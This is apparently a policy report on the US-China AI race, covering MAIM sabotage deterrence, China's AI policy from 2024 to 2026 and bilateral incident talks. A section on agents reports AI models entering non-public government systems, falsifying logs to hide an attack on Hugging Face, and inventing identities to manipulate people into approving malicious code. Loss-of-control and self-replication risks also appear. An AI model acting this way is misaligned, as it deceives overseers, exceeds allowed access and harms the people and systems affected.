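Katzke and Futerman see the danger of attack as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could prevent a race even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His co-authors are Eric Schmidt, whose commission had warned about China's progress in 2021, and Alexandr Wang, who had told Trump to win the AI war.

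Even so, the three of them oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because satellites would easily find it, many of the best researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens, and China would respond before it succeeded. They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. They consider loss of control highly likely if anyone tries this at full speed.

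A country racing to build advanced AI would endanger other countries whether it kept control of the result or lost it. Other countries would therefore have reason to disable the project, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

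Their ladder of escalation starts with espionage, which would require only an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone at most AI companies. Next come hidden attacks that corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, followed by open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations. Missile strikes on data centres are near the top, below threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection, since saboteurs could still get in during construction. Building it could also take three to five times as long, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

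The three authors don't expect this balance to maintain itself. It requires several conditions:

- Each side knows that the other is ready to sabotage its projects and what would provoke it.
- Neither side tries to make its data centres invulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences for a similar reason.
- Governments can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary services. Inspections would help, and AI inspectors might be able to report a violation without revealing other secrets.
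- Advanced chips stay out of the hands of terrorists and reckless regimes.
- Large data centres are far from cities, so that an attack on one does not kill many people.

If MAIM worked, the Party could block an American superintelligence without building its own. That would lower the probability that the United States builds AGI in the earlier calculation of the Party's chances, and make abstaining more attractive. The United States could likewise stop the Party from using superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

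### Detection, thresholds and escalation

The plan depends on knowing what a rival is doing. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. The political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because progress lies in data, private code and computers that outsiders cannot examine. Even a spy inside the building might misjudge the danger, since tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often misleading. As a result, a state could sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

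It is also unclear when a state should act. Hendrycks and his colleagues distinguish fully autonomous research from research in which AI only assists people, but the second could gradually turn into the first. Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. No particular percentage of AI-written code would mark the start of a recursion. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event, the launch, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack preparations that look much like ordinary business.

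Hidden sabotage is also a poor deterrent. Training runs often fail on their own, and Hendrycks and his co-authors count this as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But engineers who think they have found a bug will fix it and try again. To deter them, the saboteur has to reveal that the failure was deliberate, and then the victim may retaliate. Mueller raises the opposite problem, that a country hoping to deter sabotage by threatening punishment may never find out whom to punish.

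As for missiles, Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this might change if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very fast, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. So a threat to attack would be least believable early on, when an attack might do the most good, and most believable in a crisis, when leaders would have little time to think. Taiwan also makes much of the world's advanced chips, which adds to the danger of a war there.

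None of the historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* shows that the threat of sabotage makes a government abandon a programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built large arsenals. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. Sabotage can delay a determined government, and a delay might be valuable in AI.

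Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a less ambitious approach. They would make the United States better able to withstand AI attacks and avoid disaster whatever course the technology took, rather than try to win the race or slow it. One advantage is that nobody would have to recognise the decisive moment in time.

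### Could faster development be safer?

Kreps defends developing AGI quickly. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and may assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Since she expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, a slow approach would leave governments in this uncertainty for a long time.

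She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis, for example to see how a blockade would affect the other side's politics or how a rival would interpret a military exercise. If several countries' systems made similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other. Under her proposal, countries and companies would keep their own systems rather than share one, but would agree on how to test them and present the results.

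Her Cold War comparison partly weakens her argument. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years later, so getting the weapon did not end the uncertainty. The forecasts might also be poor where they mattered most, because the distorted data that could mislead China's own leaders could also mislead other governments about China.

Kreps argues for development that is fast and fairly open, with published test results and some information about computing power. She admits that China might prefer secrecy, which could put an open country at a disadvantage. A race is likely to make both countries more secretive. The Action Plan's support for models that anyone can download and inspect fits her proposal, but a secret Manhattan Project would not.

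Miles Brundage, who replies to her in the same collection, says competition is already making companies careless. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short, and hurrying would save little time and leave less of it for safety.

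Rendall and his co-authors agree with Brundage about haste, and add that the United States might lose a race it had started. They also worry that countries might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons if they felt they were falling behind. The Soviet Union had a partly automated launch system, known as the "dead hand".

Rendall and his co-authors propose that countries research alignment and give the results away, even to rivals, because every country is in danger if one of them loses control of a superintelligence. The proposal is attractive because it does not require inspections or trust. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But if American researchers showed Beijing how to make AI obedient, they would weaken Tegmark's reason for expecting the Party to hold back and make AGI safer for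 a dictatorship to build. Rendall and his co-authors recognise part of this problem, warning that leaders will probably want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

### Who gains from the race framing?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He asks whether giving up the rules would make a country safer, leaving aside whether the race is real. He thinks the belief depends on three claims: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that a faster country is more secure.

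He answers the first claim by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. That gap measures test scores, and an eight-month lead of the kind CAISI found in 2026 could still matter if AI were improving very fast. But the narrowing suggests that a country would be giving up its rules for a rather short advantage. His evidence on the second claim is weaker because much of the research concerns environmental regulation. Carmakers may have adapted well to pollution limits, but that doesn't show what mandatory testing would cost an AI company. He answers the third claim by arguing that countries without safeguards would make propaganda and biological weapons easier for everyone to produce, including their enemies.

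If every country reasons this way, each will weaken its rules because the others might, which he calls mutually assured deregulation. He believes the idea survives because technology companies want to avoid oversight and politicians like simple stories. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the race gives American AI companies the patronage of their own government and potentially of many others. Transformer's article is based on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. The study describes technology companies as "power brokers" in the US-China relationship, and Transformer says they promote the race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings.

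However, the companies disagree about selling advanced chips to China, which Nvidia wants to do and Anthropic wants to prevent. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a group that opposes safety rules because the rules might let China win, but would sell chips to any buyer, including America's adversaries. People can therefore use the race framing to argue for opposite chip policies, so it cannot by itself explain which one Washington chose.

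A company can also profit from a claim that is true. Rendall and his co-authors think some executives believe what they say about China, while others may be exaggerating. They compare the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with special access to information overstated foreign threats for their own benefit. American officials face a version of the dictator's information problem, because much of what they know about advanced AI comes from companies that want something from them. But unlike most officials in Beijing, they can hear from critics who are not afraid to contradict them.

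## Is China racing to superintelligence? The evidence from 2024 to 2026

American companies gain from describing China as a rival in a race to AGI, but that does not settle whether China is racing. The public evidence consists of what Chinese leaders write, what the state funds, what Chinese companies say they want and how good their models are. These can conflict. For example, a founder may want to build superintelligence while the government is focused on factories, or the government may want superintelligence but lack the chips to build it.

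Chinese leaders' statements on AI are harder to interpret in translation because some key terms have more than one meaning. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the same phrase can refer to an AI that escapes human control, a data leak or a threat to the state. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 debate between an invented "Believer" and an invented "Skeptic", describes the confusion this caused. When the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* in spring 2023, some foreigners took this as a commitment to AGI. A few months later, an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the term as AI that can do several tasks rather than one, and said it was at an early stage.

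### What China's leaders say they fear

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of senior Party officials that sets the country's economic and social direction, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The Carnegie Endowment translates the word as "safety", while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke use "security" in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). The plenum listed the measure under public safety, near disaster response and food and medicine supervision, which suggests a fear of accidents and disorder. It did not mention loss of control or danger to Party rule. Some foreign observers expected the government to then set up an institute for the safety of the most advanced AI, but Carnegie found no clear sign of one for months.

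Xi Jinping used stronger words in April 2025, when he told a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. Carnegie takes this as a sign of growing concern about the most advanced systems. But Xi did not say which risks he meant. The remedies under discussion in China at the time, such as technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, would be as useful against deepfakes or a failing power grid as against an AI system that had escaped. At the same session, Xi also called for self-reliance in AI and a focus on practical uses.

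The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, also focused on practical uses. It set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer notes that the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The dangers its drafters listed, including opaque models, false answers and discrimination, are product faults, not capabilities that someone could use to overthrow the Party.

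The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, a more technical document, addresses loss of control most plainly. TC260, the committee that set the pass rates for chatbots, published it under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and does not rule out that a future system might gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. It lists this danger alongside many ordinary ones, such as biased data and cyberattacks. The framework guides companies and officials but sets no penalties, so it is good evidence that Chinese regulators are aware of the idea but much weaker evidence that they would stop a project because of it.

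In March 2026 the legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the years to 2030. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The mention is brief and commits China to "explore development paths" for AGI. In a report to the same session, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, called for AI legislation and faster work on a system for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. According to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), this was slightly more specific than the brief reference a year earlier. Xi then spoke of "loss of control" in June, while Chen Yixin, the security minister, put social stability first in September.

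Chinese leaders have often mentioned the risk of disorder and increasingly mentioned loss of control, but none of these five texts presents AI as a danger to Party rule. That fear is clearer in the chatbot rules and in the National Security Commission's 2023 discussion of political security. Its absence from the five texts does not prove much, because leaders who worried about losing power to AI would be unlikely to say so publicly.

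### Experts in both countries describe similar dangers

Chinese scientists have been more explicit about extreme AI risks than China's leaders. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements about them from senior scientists, officials and company staff in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested that a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants.

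Fang Binxing, widely known as the father of China's Great Firewall, evidently worried about more than controlling information. He wrote in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive", harm people to protect themselves and end up fighting humanity.

The American statements in the collection are similar to the Chinese ones. Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned senators about AI systems that escape control, and Congressman Don Beyer said that even a one in 1,000 chance of human extinction was too high to ignore. The main difference Wasil and Durgin found was that Chinese discussion of AI security also covered speech that might subvert the state.

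The collection includes only statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so it cannot show how common such views are in either country. Zeng and Fang might be speaking for most of their colleagues or for a few. The comparison does refute the claim, sometimes used by American companies to argue against regulation, that Chinese experts are unaware of the danger. It provides little evidence about the government, and Carnegie judged that until early 2025 China's progress on such risks was largely confined to its scientists.

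### What the state pays for

A government that believed the first superintelligence would decide the balance of power would probably gather its best chips in a few places and give them to its strongest researchers. In spring 2026, Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to do this.

Earlier spending followed the same pattern. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that an AI "megaproject" announced after the 2017 plan received about $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry invited bids for work on AGI, but the projects needed data centres of only 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry put AGI in the same funding round as humanoid robots and the metaverse.

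The sums have grown since then. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years. That is about $28 billion a year for robots, new materials, biological manufacturing and low-altitude aircraft as well as AI models. ChinaTalk's Believer replies that the bank prioritised computing centres in eight designated hubs, which could concentrate much of the money. But state banks are risk-averse, and AGI research is among the riskiest things they could fund.

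The new five-year plan can be read either way. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Yet Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese models were doing. German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* explains that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology and is prioritizing its spread through the economy. The order of the chapters on industry fits this reading, since they cover upgrading traditional factories before emerging industries in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

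The lack of giant clusters would be weaker evidence against a race if China were trying to reach AGI another way. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) finds that the country's leading state-funded institutes are exploring alternatives to large language models. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, believe that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. An American official who counts only data centres could miss such work. But the institutes have not shown that their methods lead to AGI, and a government racing to build it would be unlikely to rely on these methods.

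Beijing guards its AI industry more closely than it used to. Carnegie reports that provincial officials screen investors who want to meet DeepSeek, that recruiters have been told not to approach its staff, and that some employees have reportedly handed in their passports. The authorities have also told leading researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures suggest that Beijing considers the technology strategically valuable. But they fall well short of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and DeepSeek still publishes models that anyone can download.

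### What the companies want

Several Chinese founders say openly that they are trying to build AGI. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, described research on superintelligence and keeping it aligned, and wanted to lead the world.

Alibaba matters more because it has far more money. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "ultimate goal" and in February 2025 committed more than 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, to computing over three years. In September 2025 he presented AGI as a step toward superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the established companies explicitly pursuing superintelligence.

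Wu's stated reason was commercial. He expected AGI to have more than 80 per cent of human capabilities, and reasoned that because wages make up half of global output, AGI would create the world's largest industry. A company can pursue that market without intending to disarm the United States, and the same is true of several American companies. But Washington would find a Chinese superintelligence no less alarming if Alibaba had built it for profit.

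Some Chinese executives don't share this ambition. Robin Li of Baidu said that today's best AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI gave up developing the large general models that other products are built on. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than America's and competes in other ways. Transformer lists these as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

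A lack of money also limits the enthusiasts. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, complained that Chinese investors wanted quick profits. DeepSeek avoided the problem because its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, funded it entirely.

The state has not taken up the founders' goal either. Liang met Xi and Premier Li Qiang after DeepSeek's success, but the premier's next annual report promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, whom Elon Musk reportedly met on his 2023 visit, said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses that as diplomacy, and has better evidence in an article by Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI. Writing in the *People's Daily* in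 February 2025, Gao described a transition from weak to strong AI and called the technology a strategic height in competition between great powers. The article shows that the idea of a contest was acceptable in the Party's own newspaper, though one adviser's article is not a policy.

### How far behind China is

By March 2026 Chinese developers had produced seven of the 28 most capable language models on one widely used index, according to Caixin. That spring, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks.

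The British estimate is the most recent of these, but also the narrowest. It measures skill at breaking into computers, which is relevant to war and espionage, and the Hugging Face attack showed what AI agents can do with that skill. The estimate does not cover how well a model designs experiments, runs a factory or carries out AI research without help, or how many copies of the model a country can run. A six-month gap also means more when models are improving quickly.

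The race that Aschenbrenner describes depends on AI that improves itself, so AI research matters most in it. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* says that, on current assessments, China "is not close" to such AI.

Some of China's progress may also depend on American models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have been accused of distilling other companies' models on a large scale. These are only accusations, and the commission is not neutral, since it recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. If the accusations are true, the gap in test scores makes China look closer to winning than it is. Distillation can bring a company almost level with the leader for little money, but it cannot put the company ahead because it requires an existing model to learn from.

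The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in test scores. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba's plan, which was the largest AI infrastructure investment that a private Chinese company had announced by early 2025, averages about $17.5 billion a year, roughly a ninth as much. The comparison is inexact because Alibaba's plan dates from a year earlier and construction costs less in China.

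Computing power determines how many automated researchers a country could run at once. A country with a model as good as its rival's but a ninth of the chips could run about 1,100 for every 10,000 its rival ran.

A central question in the dispute is whether China lacks the chips for enormous clusters or the will to build them. The Believer says that Chinese companies would build such clusters if American export controls let them. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood half idle. Both may be partly right. Many of those chips were probably worse than Nvidia's best, and joining 100,000 of them into one working cluster is difficult. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese companies,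 with fewer chips and less capital, to bet everything on scale. On her account, scarcity shaped the strategy, so more chips might change it.

### Four ways to read the evidence

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes furthest in rejecting the claim that China is racing to superintelligence. In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he accepts that AI might at some point let the leading country hold its advantage indefinitely. But he denies that China has acted on that belief. He thinks the fiction is dangerous because it could provoke a real race, as he and Cave had warned in 2018.

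He and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and consider today's methods promising but probably inadequate. The Wire China article concludes that the real race to AGI is between American companies. The evidence on state spending supports this conclusion well. The conclusion is harder to reconcile with Liang and Wu, who are not American and chose the goal themselves, though neither has spoken of using AGI to dominate other countries. The article also predates the five-year plan's reference to AGI, and the top leaders' private views could differ from what their advisers publish.

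If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, China's leaders are holding back because they doubt that AGI is near, not because they fear for the Party's power, so their restraint does not confirm Tegmark's prediction. This restraint could end abruptly, since a single impressive system might persuade them otherwise.

In Carnegie's account, China's leaders loosen AI rules when they feel technologically weak and tighten them when they feel strong. This explains changes in policy without assuming either a race or a fear of superintelligence. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, at the end of a year when China's economy grew by only about 3 per cent. Protests against Covid lockdowns broke out the same month, and by June 2023 youth unemployment was above 20 per cent. Scholars openly criticised the regulator's strict draft rules for chatbots, and Baidu quietly lobbied against them. The final version was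 milder, and the NDRC, the agency responsible for economic growth, became its second signatory. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the mood with a phrase common in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

This account suggests that China may take fewer safety precautions when it is behind. In the 2013 race model, a team close behind the leader takes few precautions, and Carnegie describes a government that relaxes its rules when it is trying to catch up. But the evidence for this pattern is only a few changes of direction since 2017, and most of the rules concerned content and the power of big companies. A government might relax censorship and still take loss of control seriously. Carnegie was also unsure what the government would do after DeepSeek's success, when confidence was high but the economy was weak. The government has shown similar hesitation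 over its AI law, which remains unfinished. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite work on the law since 2023 as a sign of commitment, but Carnegie says the government put off a comprehensive law in favour of smaller steps, and in March 2026 the NDRC was still asking for legislation.

The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, portrays China as a determined competitor that hinders its own progress. Xi wants AI to rescue the economy and give the army a decisive edge, including through "intelligentised" warfare, which aims to control the will of enemy commanders. But the Party also wants stability, and the article cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI and related machines could displace about 26 per cent of Chinese jobs over two decades. It argues that the biggest obstacles to China's ambitions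 are restrictions on data and political speech, a "straitjacket" that the Party could loosen if it chose. Despite its headline, the article does not describe a plan for a controlled intelligence explosion.

That argument has held up poorly for chatbots, because DeepSeek and others came within months of the American leaders while obeying the censors. It may hold up better for AI that improves itself. A company that let thousands of agents redesign its next model would have to give up human review of much of the work, and the Party, which insists that named managers sign each assessment, may find that hard to accept.

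The hawkish reading is that a country that is behind loses nothing by talking about safety. If Beijing could persuade the United States to slow down, it would gain time to catch up, and reassuring speeches might discourage Washington from tightening export controls. Aschenbrenner's forecast that China will start late and catch up fast fits the same facts. This reading explains why official warnings are so general and why Framework 2.0 has no penalties. It explains less well why Chinese scientists such as Fang were writing about machines fighting humanity in 2020, long before such statements had any diplomatic use, or why TC260 addresses its warnings to Chinese companies in Chinese.

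The hawkish reading is also hard to refute, because almost anything Beijing does while it is behind can be interpreted as patience. On this reading, a clever rival would both give a speech about safety and refuse to build giant clusters.

### What would tell the readings apart

A piece of evidence is useful only if it is more likely under one reading than another. Let p be the probability, before seeing the evidence, that China is racing. Let a be the chance of seeing the evidence if China is racing, and b the chance if it is not. The new probability is:

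(p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose someone puts the probability that China is racing to superintelligence at 40 per cent. If a racing China would make speeches about safety 80 per cent of the time, and a China that was not racing 90 per cent of the time, hearing such a speech lowers the probability only to 37 per cent. Scattered chips are stronger evidence. If a racing China would leave its chips scattered 20 per cent of the time, and a China that was not racing 90 per cent of the time, seeing them scattered lowers the probability from 40 to 13 per cent. A hawk would say that a racing China with too few good chips might well leave them scattered for now, and would raise the 20 per cent to 60. The probability then falls only to 31 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how two sides can look at the same data centres and disagree about whether China is racing.

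Better evidence would come from a choice that is costly to Beijing. The readings make different predictions about what it would do if Chinese models drew level with American ones:

| Reading | What Beijing would do after catching up |
|---|---|
| The race is a fiction | Keep spreading AI through the economy and leave the chips scattered |
| Policy follows confidence | Tighten control over AI companies, especially if the economy recovers |
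| Ambition in a straitjacket | Push for military and economic leadership, but slow its own companies with approvals |
| Safety talk is cheap | Gather chips and researchers in a few projects and talk less about safety |

The most revealing case would be a leading Chinese company seeking to train or release a system that its own tests had shown to be hard to control. Chinese regulators have delayed AI products before. Baidu demonstrated Ernie Bot in March 2023 and waited months for permission to offer it to the public, but the rules behind that delay were mainly about content. If Beijing stopped a valuable project because of the risk of losing control, and accepted falling further behind, that would be strong evidence against the hawkish reading. Approving the project would suggest that Framework 2.0 has little practical effect.

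China's choice of chips is evidence of whether it is racing, even before it reaches parity with the United States. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a radical concentration of resources together with a change in what leaders say in public. American sales of the H200 make a failure to concentrate resources harder to blame on a shortage of chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that Chinese leaders have been pressing AI companies to use domestic hardware. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would want the best chips it could get, whoever made them. Accepting worse chips to build a domestic industry makes more sense for a country that expects the competition to last for decades, or expects Washington to cut off the supply again.

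## US-China talks on AI as a shared risk, 2023 to November 2026

In September 2026, after earlier talks had achieved little, the United States and China promised to warn each other about AI accidents. Hawks discount Beijing's speeches about AI safety because Beijing gives up little by making them. The promise is more demanding, because a government that keeps it has to admit a mistake and reveal something about the system that made it.

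### The first talks, 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of advanced AI. The United States and China both signed the closing declaration, which mentioned the potential for "serious, even catastrophic" harm. The same month, the two countries recognised a need for formal bilateral talks, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, with modest results.

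Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the American delegation consisted of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Chhabra later joined Anthropic. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted to manage particular risks.

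In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the Shenzhen meeting, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The understanding was narrow, because a president who makes the final decision himself may still rely on software to tell him whether missiles are coming.

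The Geneva channel ended when Trump succeeded Biden. A participant in the handover, quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), said he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested.

### Agents that broke into other people's computers

Anthropic's release of a powerful new model, Mythos, in the spring of 2026 alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, they quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The July attack on Hugging Face, which came after this agreement, gave the negotiators a concrete case to discuss.

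It was one of several incidents. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during what the company called an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

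A government can worry about escaped AI agents without believing in superintelligence. An agent that escapes from a company in California can damage computers in Shanghai, and the Chinese government might mistake the damage for an American attack. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warned of that mistake. She also called a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic and recommended narrow steps, such as joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents.

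The models in all these cases came from American companies. Chinese companies may have had fewer accidents or may have said less about them. Either way, Beijing had reason to see American AI as the more immediate danger. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Americans usually make the opposite complaint, that Washington has to be careful because Beijing will not be.

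### The quarrel over slowing down

When Dario Amodei called in September for slower AI development, both governments were suspicious at first. Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to give the United States an advantage, ChinaTechNews reports.

Each accusation applies to a different kind of slowdown. If American companies slowed down alone, China would gain, as Trump feared. But Amodei wanted to combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls, which would preserve the American lead, so the Chinese accusation against his proposal had some merit. A slowdown that bound both countries equally would still favour whoever was ahead when it began, so Beijing would find it hard to accept.

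Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, but he accepted an alert system for AI accidents. He could do both because an alert system does not require anyone to slow down. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the US-China relationship might not allow much more. He said China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up.

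### Two accounts of one summit

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng, at talks in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. The Chinese commerce ministry said that Bessent and He had set up an AI dialogue within their existing trade consultations and had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

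This arrangement avoided the mismatch of 2024 because each side sent a senior official who had his president's trust and already knew his counterpart. But neither man is a specialist in AI or weapons, and a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt talks on runaway AI agents.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House then published a list of results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), which ChinaTechNews quotes, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

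| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two sides' sentences are otherwise so similar that officials probably agreed on them together, and each side then used its own term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", its name for AI in general. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and it kept writing "AI".

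The channel's scope might depend on whether the term means only superintelligence or all AI. Superintelligence in the usual sense does not exist yet, so the two governments would have nothing to report through a channel limited to it. If the term covers all AI, minor errors could count, such as a chatbot giving the wrong train time. Neither government has published a definition that settles which meaning applies.

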